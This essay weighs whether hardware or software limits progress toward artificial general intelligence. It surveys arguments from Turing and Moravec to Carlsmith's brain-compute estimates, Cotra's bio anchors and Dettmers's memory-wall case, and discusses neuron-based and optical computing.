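# Hardware or Software as the Bottleneck to Artificial General Intelligence, and the Case for Living and Optical Components

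## The question and its history

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the range of mental tasks a person can. People have disagreed since the 1950s about what stands in its way. Some think computers are too slow, too small or too expensive. Others think nobody yet knows how to program them for general intelligence, and that better machines would do little to solve that problem. The answer affects how soon and how suddenly AGI might come, and whether it makes sense to build computers partly from something other than silicon electronics, such as living nerve cells or optical parts.

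People in this dispute often conflate two questions. The first is what limits progress toward AGI now, given the existing researchers, money and machines. The second is what would limit it in principle, for instance whether an existing computer could be an AGI if somebody wrote the right program. A person can consistently answer "hardware" to one question and "software" to the other.

### Hardware, software and data

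Hardware is the chips that calculate, the memory that holds the numbers and the links that carry data between them. Software determines which calculations the hardware does, and includes the design of an AI model and the method of training it. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. It depends on how many chips there are, how fast they are and how long they run. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second (FLOP/s) will do a little under 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days at full speed.

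A modern AI model needs compute for training and inference. In training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until the outputs fit a large body of data. Inference is running the finished model. Training has a large upfront cost, while inference costs little per request but recurs with every request. So "not enough hardware" can mean that nobody can afford to train an AGI, or that somebody could train one but few could afford to run it.

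The answer also depends on the definition of AGI, and there is no agreed definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists researchers who dispute the scientific standing of claims about AGI, and others who dispute the concepts of "intelligence" and "generality" themselves. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick requires only that a system be as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual work that can be done on a computer. His definition leaves out physical work and most whole jobs. Other definitions require the machine to cost no more than a human worker, so the price of inference becomes part of the test.

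Data is hard to classify as either hardware or software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* counts it as software, alongside network architectures and training methods, because better data can raise performance on the same chips. That seems right for a well-filtered collection of text. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, suggest that developers may get round a shortage of good data by training models on data the models generate themselves, through interaction with simulations and the real world. Generating this data takes compute, so a data shortage partly becomes a hardware shortage. Some other data, such as the result of a slow biological experiment, depends on neither chips nor code. The common convention is to include better data in software progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability.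 This is convenient, but it attributes to software some gains that came from using chips to generate data.

### What counts as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input for which a small increase would speed progress most, with the others held fixed. It need not be the most important input overall. Suppose a laboratory's researchers think of a hundred ideas worth testing each month, but its chips can test only ten. Doubling the staff would produce two hundred ideas but still only ten tests, though perhaps slightly better chosen ones. Doubling the chips would allow twenty tests. Compute is therefore the bottleneck, even though there would be nothing to test without researchers. Once the chips can test all hundred ideas, researchers become the bottleneck and additional chips would sit idle.

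Real inputs are rarely so rigid, since people with few chips can pick their experiments more carefully. Much of the modern dispute is about how far this kind of substitution can go. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes a model in which unlimited superhuman AI researchers with today's compute would speed up software progress at most about thirtyfold. Genewein and colleagues use a much less rigid accounting, multiplying the growth in compute per dollar (about 1.5-fold a year), spending on hardware (2.5-fold) and the efficiency of algorithms (threefold, on their cautious figure) to get growth in "effective compute" of roughly tenfold a year. If the inputs really do multiply like this, doubling any one of them doubles the total. The word "bottleneck" then loses most of its meaning, and the remaining question is which input is easiest to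 double.

### The dispute since 1950

The earliest well-known answer favoured software. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He concluded that building a machine that played well was "mainly one of programming", though he expected that the necessary advances in engineering would also be made. He guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough, about half the size of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Ten million was practicable at the time. He did not expect speed to be a problem, because parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

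Programming looked like a much harder problem. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, Turing estimated that sixty people would need fifty years, provided none of their work was discarded. They would write about a billion digits by hand, enough to fill the machine's whole store. He suggested a quicker method, which was to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. Modern AI development takes much the same approach, with training in place of school. But this proposal weakens his case that hardware would be adequate. A machine that has to learn most of what it knows must do a great deal of calculation before it can play the imitation game, and his figures for storage and speed seem to cover only a machine that has already learned.

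Five years later McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) took the same side in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, their plan for a two-month study by ten people. Their list of problems began with computers. They conceded that existing machines might lack the speed and memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". At least one of the four proposers knew hardware well, since Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had worked on the design of the IBM 701, a large computer then in wide use. But the proposal makes the claim in a single sentence and gives no argument for it.

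By the mid-1970s many people were disappointed with progress in AI, and Moravec (1976) blamed the computers. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, he compared the machines in AI laboratories with animal nervous systems and estimated that the machines had about a million times less processing power. He thought this gap distorted the whole field. He believed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems existed but nobody could run them, so researchers spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation and might not exist. He compared the problem to flight. An aircraft with a weak engine needs almost perfect wings, but with enough power "a shingle will fly", and engineers learn aerodynamics best once they have got something bad into the air. Faster computers would likewise let researchers try competing schemes and see which ones worked. Moravec therefore thought that both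 an intelligent machine and the search for its software need a lot of hardware. He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that a machine with human processing power would cost about a million dollars by 1986.

A reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), followed within weeks. It is unsigned, but the file's directory code, JMC, points to John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth proposers. Its author doubted that the ideas of the day would guarantee human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and called the statement about brute-force solutions "simply false". The best argument in the reply is that a computer that is too slow can still do the calculation, only later. By Moravec's figures, the laboratory's machine would need about 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to process one picture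 as fully as human vision does, and he had already used several times that much computer time. If speed were all that was missing, he should have been able to show the method working slowly.

This objection seems right against the claim about what a machine needs. It is weaker against the claim about research, because someone who waits two days for each picture will not test many ideas. McCarthy, if he wrote the comments, partly granted this. The comments say that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, which makes software the bottleneck in principle. But they also say that hardware was quite possibly the bottleneck in practice, since the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase.

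By 2010, AI's progress was hard to explain if hardware was the bottleneck. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) estimated that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, yet machine intelligence had not improved to match. More hardware had clearly helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often seemed to bring larger improvements. Salamon (2011) reported that most AI researchers at the time suspected software was the bottleneck.

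Moravec and others have argued, in various forms, that processing power beyond that of the human brain would become cheap within several decades, that the software would follow within about two more, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined this argument. Critics usually attack the middle step, the claim about software, because people could own a fast computer without knowing how to make it think. Sandberg's summary of the work adds that software development might stay slow whatever the resources. Some research has to happen in sequence because each experiment depends on the results of the one before, so 10,000 people working for a year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten.

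They also asked, more originally, what follows in each case. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first human-level AI will appear when some project can only just afford to run it, on one of the largest computers in the world. Little capacity will be left for further copies, and the AI's influence will grow about as fast as the supply of hardware. If software comes last, hardware will have kept improving in the meantime, and there will be far more of it than one human-level program needs, a surplus called a "hardware overhang". With compute per dollar improving 1.5-fold a year, a delay of twenty years would let the same budget run about 3,300 copies instead of one. The transition to AGI should therefore be fairly gradual if it comes early and abrupt if it comes late. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a transition both late and smooth.

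The argument assumes that running the AI is the main demand on hardware. This does not fit present systems very well, because training a large model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. A developer that has just trained such a model will usually have enough hardware to run many copies, so some overhang exists even when hardware is the bottleneck.

Opinion then moved back towards hardware. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) wrote that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use computation had far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. The chess programs that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, with the help of programs that learned by playing themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition,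 statistical methods that did much more calculation beat methods based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed features. Sutton argues that researchers kept favouring human knowledge because they work as if compute were constant, which is nearly true during one project but badly wrong over a slightly longer period.

Sutton's essay gives only limited support to the hardware side. Sutton selected the cases, all of them successes, and the essay does not count the problems where people added computation and got nowhere. In each case somebody also had to find a method that could turn extra compute into better performance. Sutton acknowledges this for speech recognition, where the gains came once computation was plentiful and "a means was found to put it to good use". Read this way, the lesson is mostly about which software to write: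 methods whose advantage grows with compute. Such improvements are scale-dependent, and where they dominate, the value of a better algorithm depends on how much hardware there is to run it on.

### AI in late 2026, and three proposals for new hardware

AI systems can now do much of what the early writers had in mind. Genewein and colleagues' examples include a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, directed over 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working prototype operating system from an empty folder, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver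 momentum ahead of IPO*. The model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard of AI models, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that it ranked first. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it tied with its rivals at 62 when set one step below the maximum. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI on his computer-only definition, but says it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they tested whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

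None of these limits is obviously a shortage of chips. Verifiable tasks suit current training methods because a computer can score a huge number of attempts automatically, but nobody has a comparably easy way to score research ideas. That looks more like a problem of software or data, though more compute might ease it. Kapoor and colleagues also describe the speed of human and organisational change as a bottleneck, but on AI's effects on society rather than on its abilities.

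Three proposals would change the hardware. In one, some laboratories grow living neurons on a microelectrode array, a chip with many tiny electrodes that stimulate the cells and record their signals, and try to use the tissue as part of a computer. Supporters hope that neurons will learn from fewer examples and use less power than silicon, so the proposal is also partly about learning methods.

One proposal is to use light to move data through the interconnect, the links between chips, boards and racks. Electrical wiring there uses energy and limits how quickly chips can exchange results. Moravec listed optical communication among the coming technologies in 1976, when engineers were building it into medium-distance telephone links. The aim now is to use it over the much shorter distances inside a data centre.

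Using light to calculate would go further. A photonic processor would do part of the arithmetic, typically the multiplications and additions that make up most of a neural network's work. Electronics would generally still have to store the numbers and convert them into light and back, and those conversions use energy.

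## Estimates of how much computing a brain does

The human brain is the only thing known to have general intelligence, so people have long used it as a yardstick for hardware. They estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the brain's work, then check whether such a computer exists. If the best machines fall far short, a lack of hardware could explain the lack of AGI. If one affordable chip is enough, something other than hardware must be missing.

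*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is probably the most thorough attempt at an estimate. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any mental task a brain can do, given the right software, without trying to find the smallest such number. He compares this to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one, which shows how many are enough, though a better design might need fewer.

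### Counting signals at synapses

An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, the nerve cells that carry most of its signals, and roughly as many other cells. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which runs along a fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. There the spike can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, which changes with experience.

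Carlsmith's main estimate multiplies three quantities:

- the number of synapses, which most sources put at 10^14 to 10^15, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron
- the average number of spikes reaching each synapse per second, which he puts at 0.1 to 1
- the FLOP needed to represent the effect of one spike at one synapse, from 1 to 100

Multiplying the number of synapses in the brain by the average rate at which neurons spike gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

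The brain's average firing rate is lower than many earlier writers assumed. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used rates of 10 or 100 spikes per second for the whole brain. But spikes use energy, which limits the average rate. Carlsmith relies mostly on a 2003 calculation by Lennie, who used the energy supply to estimate an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings may give higher rates because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

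The simplest model needs only one FLOP per signal. A spike either arrives or does not, and when one arrives, the computer adds the synapse's weight to a running total for the receiving neuron. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this addition. The upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for complications. The effect of a real spike, for example, rises and fades over some milliseconds, and the neural engineer Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP for that alone.

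The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. He thinks learning probably fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow, but he is less sure of this. Overall, he judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 at less than 10%.

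### Scaling up from the eye

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, rather than on a count of synapses. He chose the retina because robot vision programs already did something similar. The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

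The weak step is scaling from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec had earlier scaled by the number of neurons instead of by volume and, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, got 10^13. Carlsmith's summary of his work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), finds scaling factors from 10^3 to 10^6 defensible. It also notes that the retina does more than detect edges and motion, since it can, for instance, anticipate movement and adapt to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and scaling those up gives 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Carlsmith gives these higher figures little weight because nobody has shown that the networks are close to as efficient as they could be.

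Moravec also used chess to check his estimate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he rated Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, at 1/30 of his figure for a whole brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. This check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and many other values would have seemed just as plausible.

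Other published estimates vary much more. Participants in a workshop on brain emulation mostly expected it to require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, and simulating the random behaviour of every molecule would take about 10^43. Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Some neuroscientists start from a simple model and ask for evidence that it leaves out something important, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that it can safely be simplified. Estimates based on counting synapses tend to agree, but they share a method, so a flaw in that method would make them all wrong.

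### One chip and one data centre

Carlsmith compared his figures with the machines of 2020. The V100 chip, which cost about $10,000, did up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, did 4 × 10^17. By 2022 the best graphics chips could do about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, according to Jacob Cannell, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The accelerator chips on sale in 2026 are several times faster. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, one of these chips does more arithmetic than a brain.

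The largest AI data centres passed 100,000 chips well before 2026. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, 100,000 chips provide 10^20 FLOP/s. That would equal 100,000 brains if a brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, 1,000 brains if it needs 10^17, and a tenth of one brain if it needs 10^21. Hardware is therefore clearly insufficient only near the top of Carlsmith's range of uncertainty.

FLOP/s measure only arithmetic, but a chip also has to store its numbers and fetch them in time, which Carlsmith assumes it can do. Cannell notes that a 2022 chip capable of 10^15 operations per second could fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second from its main memory. Brains do not separate storage from arithmetic in this way, since a synapse both stores a weight and applies it.

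How serious this is depends on how much a brain stores, and estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 or more. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse, or 100 terabytes. Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, at first put the useful content at no more than about 10 gigabytes. He reasoned that perhaps a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge found in a language model, and that this part would compress to about 10^10 bits. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books or more. One recent data-centre chip can hold that much. Cannell thinks compressing the information that far would require a lot of extra calculation, and he expects an AGI to need about 1,000 chips, more for their memory than their speed.

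The calculation also leaves out most of the chemistry inside cells. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the neuron sends, so a model that gets those signals right can ignore the rest. He accepts that the brain's other kinds of signal, such as hormone-like chemicals that diffuse between cells, may well matter, but argues that modelling them should add little to the total because they are mostly slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

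Nobody has shown this to work even for a very small nervous system, though it seems reasonable. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Simple models of 302 neurons take very little computing to run, so the obstacle was not knowing what the cells do.

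### Power use and physical limits

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Some people argue from this that Carlsmith's range is too low, because evolution should have produced a computer close to the best that physics allows.

Landauer's principle, a result from thermodynamics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts would allow 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. An ordinary FLOP erases at least one bit, so an ideal computer running on the same power could do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^21 if each FLOP erases eight bits. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has said he would be surprised if biology were more than a couple of orders of magnitude from the limit. If he is right, replacing a brain might take 10^19 FLOP/s or more, which is at least 10,000 times Carlsmith's best guess.

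Byrnes replies that the brain spends much of its energy moving information, which the principle does not cover. A long fibre carrying a spike uses energy along its whole length to pump charged atoms across its membrane, though the message arrives unchanged. One spike in the cortex uses some ten billion times the basic unit of thermal energy. For the brain to be near the limit, each spike would have to do the work of millions of FLOP, and nothing known about neurons suggests that. A 1998 study by Laughlin and colleagues found that synapses and cells use between 10^5 and 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum. Byrnes's argument seems stronger. The brain may still be close to the best that living cells can do, since they have to grow and feed themselves and cannot be redesigned from scratch.

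The brain's efficiency advantage over chips depends heavily on the FLOP/s estimate. A brain doing the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets about 270 times as much arithmetic per joule as an RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs that does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s on about 450 watts. The advantage would be less than threefold at 10^13 FLOP/s and about 27,000-fold at 10^17. So part of the case for computing with living neurons depends on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of 1,000.

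### Training a mind

The estimates so far are for running a mind, but training can take far more computing. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train.

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, used brain estimates to forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her 2020 draft report, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises, treats compute as the main bottleneck. She proposed several "anchors", or guesses at how much compute training would take with 2020 methods, and gave each a probability.

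| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about what a brain does from birth to age 32, with an upward adjustment | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets useful feedback within about 17 minutes of experience | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
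| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes up to about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

Thirty-two years is almost exactly 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^24 FLOP in that time. The lifetime figure is larger, and most of the difference seems to be a penalty Cotra applied because she judged the learning methods of 2020 to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based this partly on how other inventions compare with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. In a comment reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objects that such comparisons would have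 given nearly the same penalty twenty years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

To estimate the computing done by evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. People sometimes treat the result as an upper bound because they think repeating evolution would surely be enough to produce general intelligence. But the animals also needed an environment, and *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that simulating a rich enough one could take far more computing than the text or simple games on which developers usually train AI.

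Combining the anchors with trends in prices, spending and algorithms gave a median date of 2052, which now looks much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which she based mostly on one study of image recognition. Epoch AI's later data put the factor at 3. Physical compute also grew faster than expected, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the new figures into an updated version of the model, its forecast for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that her January forecasts of AI's software engineering ability already looked much too conservative, ten months before they were due.

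Alexander adds that the strange anchors hardly mattered, because the extreme ones cancel out and the most plausible one lies near the average. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply from the same year, objects that a method that produces absurd answers at both ends deserves little trust in the middle. Both points seem right. When effective compute grows more than tenfold a year, a 1,000-fold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only about three years, so the forecast never depended much on knowing how much computing a brain does. For the same reason, a plausible corrected date is very little evidence that the anchors were right.

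### The case that software is missing

If one chip can do as much computing as a brain, AI companies have for years owned enough hardware to run an AGI. On this view, they have not built one because nobody has found the right learning method.

Byrnes makes the strongest form of the case, giving a 75% chance that a single RTX 4090 could run an AGI at human speed. By AGI he means a machine as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he assumes that people have already discovered how to build it and have spent about three years making it efficient. He takes the low end of Carlsmith's inputs, with 10^14 synapses and one FLOP per signal. He then argues that a programmer who understood the brain's methods could run them directly, without imitating neurons, which might cut the computing needed by another factor of 100 or so. He compares this to imitating old games consoles. A perfectly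 faithful imitation of a 1990 Super Nintendo needed a PC with a clock about 1,000 times faster than the console's, but PCs of the 1990s could run the same games well enough with a looser imitation. He admits that he does not justify the factor of 100.

The argument also applies to training. A brain running at 10^14 FLOP/s for twenty years would perform about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Even at 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would by age 32 have used less than half the compute that Google used to train its PaLM language model (about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP). Neither model could do nearly as wide a range of tasks as an adult. People also learn from far fewer examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero trained by playing 4.9 million games of Go against itself, and a person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. AlphaGo Zero became better than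 any human player, but a professional reaches most of that strength in one or two decades.

All this depends on the brain estimate, which may be too low. At 10^17 FLOP/s, 32 years of life comes to 10^26 FLOP, and the comparison with PaLM is no longer evidence about methods. Byrnes's biggest worry is that researchers may fail to find some principle that makes the brain efficient, and build AGI by brute force instead. In that case, the missing piece would in principle be software, but hardware would determine who could build an AGI and when.

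Hardware may also be part of the reason people learn from so little data. Carl Shulman has suggested that, by the rules developers use to match a model's size to its training data, a network as large as the brain should train for millions of years. Humans die long before that, so evolution produced a very large network that trains only briefly. If larger networks learn more from each example, some of the human advantage comes from size, and a better algorithm on a small computer would not reproduce that part. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it is most of the explanation.

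The other reply is that finding the method may take a great deal of compute, even if using it does not. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain. The human genome contains only a few billion bits, so whatever evolution found has a short description, but even something with a short description can take a lot of compute to find. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the necessary design by trial and error, but recent history is not encouraging. Epoch AI notes that researchers had proposed many of deep learning's successful methods decades earlier, and that these methods became competitive only when people had enough compute to run them properly.

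The results of 2026 count against one version of the missing-software argument. In Liron and Byrnes (2025), *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom*, Byrnes argued that large language models would plateau, but they show little sign of it so far. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI among its evidence, and the eight-day software project described earlier also suggests continued progress. Alexander found in February that no paradigm change had occurred since 2020. The nearest thing was letting models compute for longer before they answer. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* treats that as the kind of shift Cotra's critics had predicted, though one commenter replied that running models for longer soon costs more than hiring people.

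Moravec's old forecast also looks fairly accurate. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. The RTX 4090, released in 2022, comes very close to his figure if one instruction counts as one FLOP. AI approached human ability in the same decade, roughly as he would have expected if computing power determines the rate of progress. But it did so in large data centres, after training runs that, on most estimates, used far more computing than a brain does during childhood. The successes of 2026 show that present methods go a long way with enough hardware, but not whether there is a method that needs much less computing.

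AI's failures fit the missing-software argument better. AI still struggles to run a business, according to 80,000 Hours, and expert reviewers have rejected its attempts at open-ended research. Both jobs require learning on the spot from a few expensive mistakes. Byrnes argues that the important human advantage is "not knowing how to do a task, and then figuring it out".

Cotra's penalty allows a rough test of how much of that gap ordinary progress has closed. If learning methods were 300 times less efficient than the brain in 2020 and have improved threefold a year since, they should have caught up by about 2026. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, small by current standards, should then produce a system with the abilities of an adult. No developer has produced such a system with a run of that size. Either the gap was much larger than 300-fold, which is quite possible given how Cotra arrived at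 that figure, or most of the progress that researchers measure on benchmarks is not progress towards learning the way people do.

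## Whether chips can keep improving

Today's learning methods work better with more compute, so hardware would become the bottleneck if chips stopped improving and nobody could afford many more of them. Tim Dettmers, who works on efficient AI computing at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that point is close. His *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) is probably the strongest recent argument that hardware is the limit.

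### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers points out that a computer has to bring numbers together before it can calculate with them. Smaller transistors make the calculation more efficient, but they do much less to reduce the resources needed to move data, which by his account grow with the square of the distance. A chip's three levels of cache, the small stores of memory near its arithmetic circuits, use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have further to travel. As arithmetic became more efficient, designers gave memory a growing share of each chip, and it now takes up almost all the area. Dettmers thinks a manufacturer could easily fit 10^19 FLOP/s of arithmetic on one chip, but the memory could not supply numbers fast enough to make it useful.

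Dettmers then argues that designers have run out of ways round this problem. Performance per cost "maxed out" around 2018, he writes, and later gains came from features that a designer can add only once. These included 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers together), high-bandwidth memory, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, so little precision is left to give up. Dettmers, who has studied which number formats work best, expects any further change to save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. Better arrangements of chips within racks and data centres still help, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

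Finally, Dettmers accepts that bigger training runs produce better models, but he thinks steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. In particle physics, for example, each more fundamental experiment costs far more than the one before. In his view, chips used to improve fast enough to offset this growth, so developers got steady progress for roughly steady spending, but now spending has to grow exponentially. He estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years".

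The argument about chips is not enough to support the title. Dettmers's definition of AGI also includes physical work, and he thinks the data needed to train robots costs too much to collect. That could be true however good chips become. He also rejects the idea that a superintelligent AI would overcome these limits, because he considers the transformer, the network design behind current language models, close to the best that physics allows.

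### The memory wall

Engineers use the term "memory wall" for the growing gap between a chip's arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its memory. An older hardware study, reposted by ALLPCB, found that arithmetic speed doubled about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. Over ten years, that gives roughly 20 times the arithmetic speed but about 5 times the bandwidth.

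According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, Nvidia's B200, a current chip, can do 9 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second and read 8 terabytes per second from its main memory. Eight terabytes hold 16 trillion 4-bit weights, the adjustable numbers in a model, so the chip must do about 560 operations with each weight it reads to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. A language model needs only about two, a multiplication and an addition, for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. So the chip has to process about 280 tokens at a time.

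This is fairly easy in training, because the text already exists and a chip can process thousands of tokens together. Inference is harder, since a model usually writes an answer one token at a time. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the example of eight B200s serving the language model GLM-5 to one user. The chips must read about 21 gigabytes of weights per token, and together they can read 64 terabytes per second, which limits them to about 3,047 tokens per second. Even at that speed, they would use less than 0.5 per cent of their rated arithmetic capacity. Real systems are much slower, because the chips also lose time starting and synchronising many small programs.

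The wall has not stopped inference from improving, though. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips grew by 4.0 to 4.5 times a year, partly because companies bought more chips. Epoch also has an index of how many requests chips can serve at once when running AI agents, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By mid-2026 the capacity of all AI chips sold had grown 4.6-fold in a year on this index, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

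According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the index, moving from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 multiplies a single chip's capacity by eight, but the next step, to the Vera Rubin generation, should multiply it by only about 2.2. These figures are modelled, and in a test with the Kimi K3 model the GB300 reached about half its predicted throughput. The smaller second step fits Dettmers's claim that such gains run out. Still, doubling capacity in one generation is a meaningful improvement, and engineers can try other remedies, including optical links between chips.

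### How much arithmetic goes unused

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply about a week after the essay. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' rated arithmetic capacity, and inference often uses less than 10%. Fu thinks that designing software and hardware together could recover much of the unused capacity. He also points out that developers trained the models of 2025 on older chips, so those models are weak evidence of what the newest hardware can do.

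Utilisation is the number of operations a job needs, divided by the number the chips could have done at their rated speed in the time the job took. Suppose a developer uses 15 trillion tokens to train a model that uses 40 billion weights for each token. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the job needs 3.6 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips rated at 10^15 FLOP/s could finish it in 100 hours. If the run takes 500 hours, utilisation is 20%. Better software that raised utilisation to 40% would save as much time as adding another 10,000 chips.

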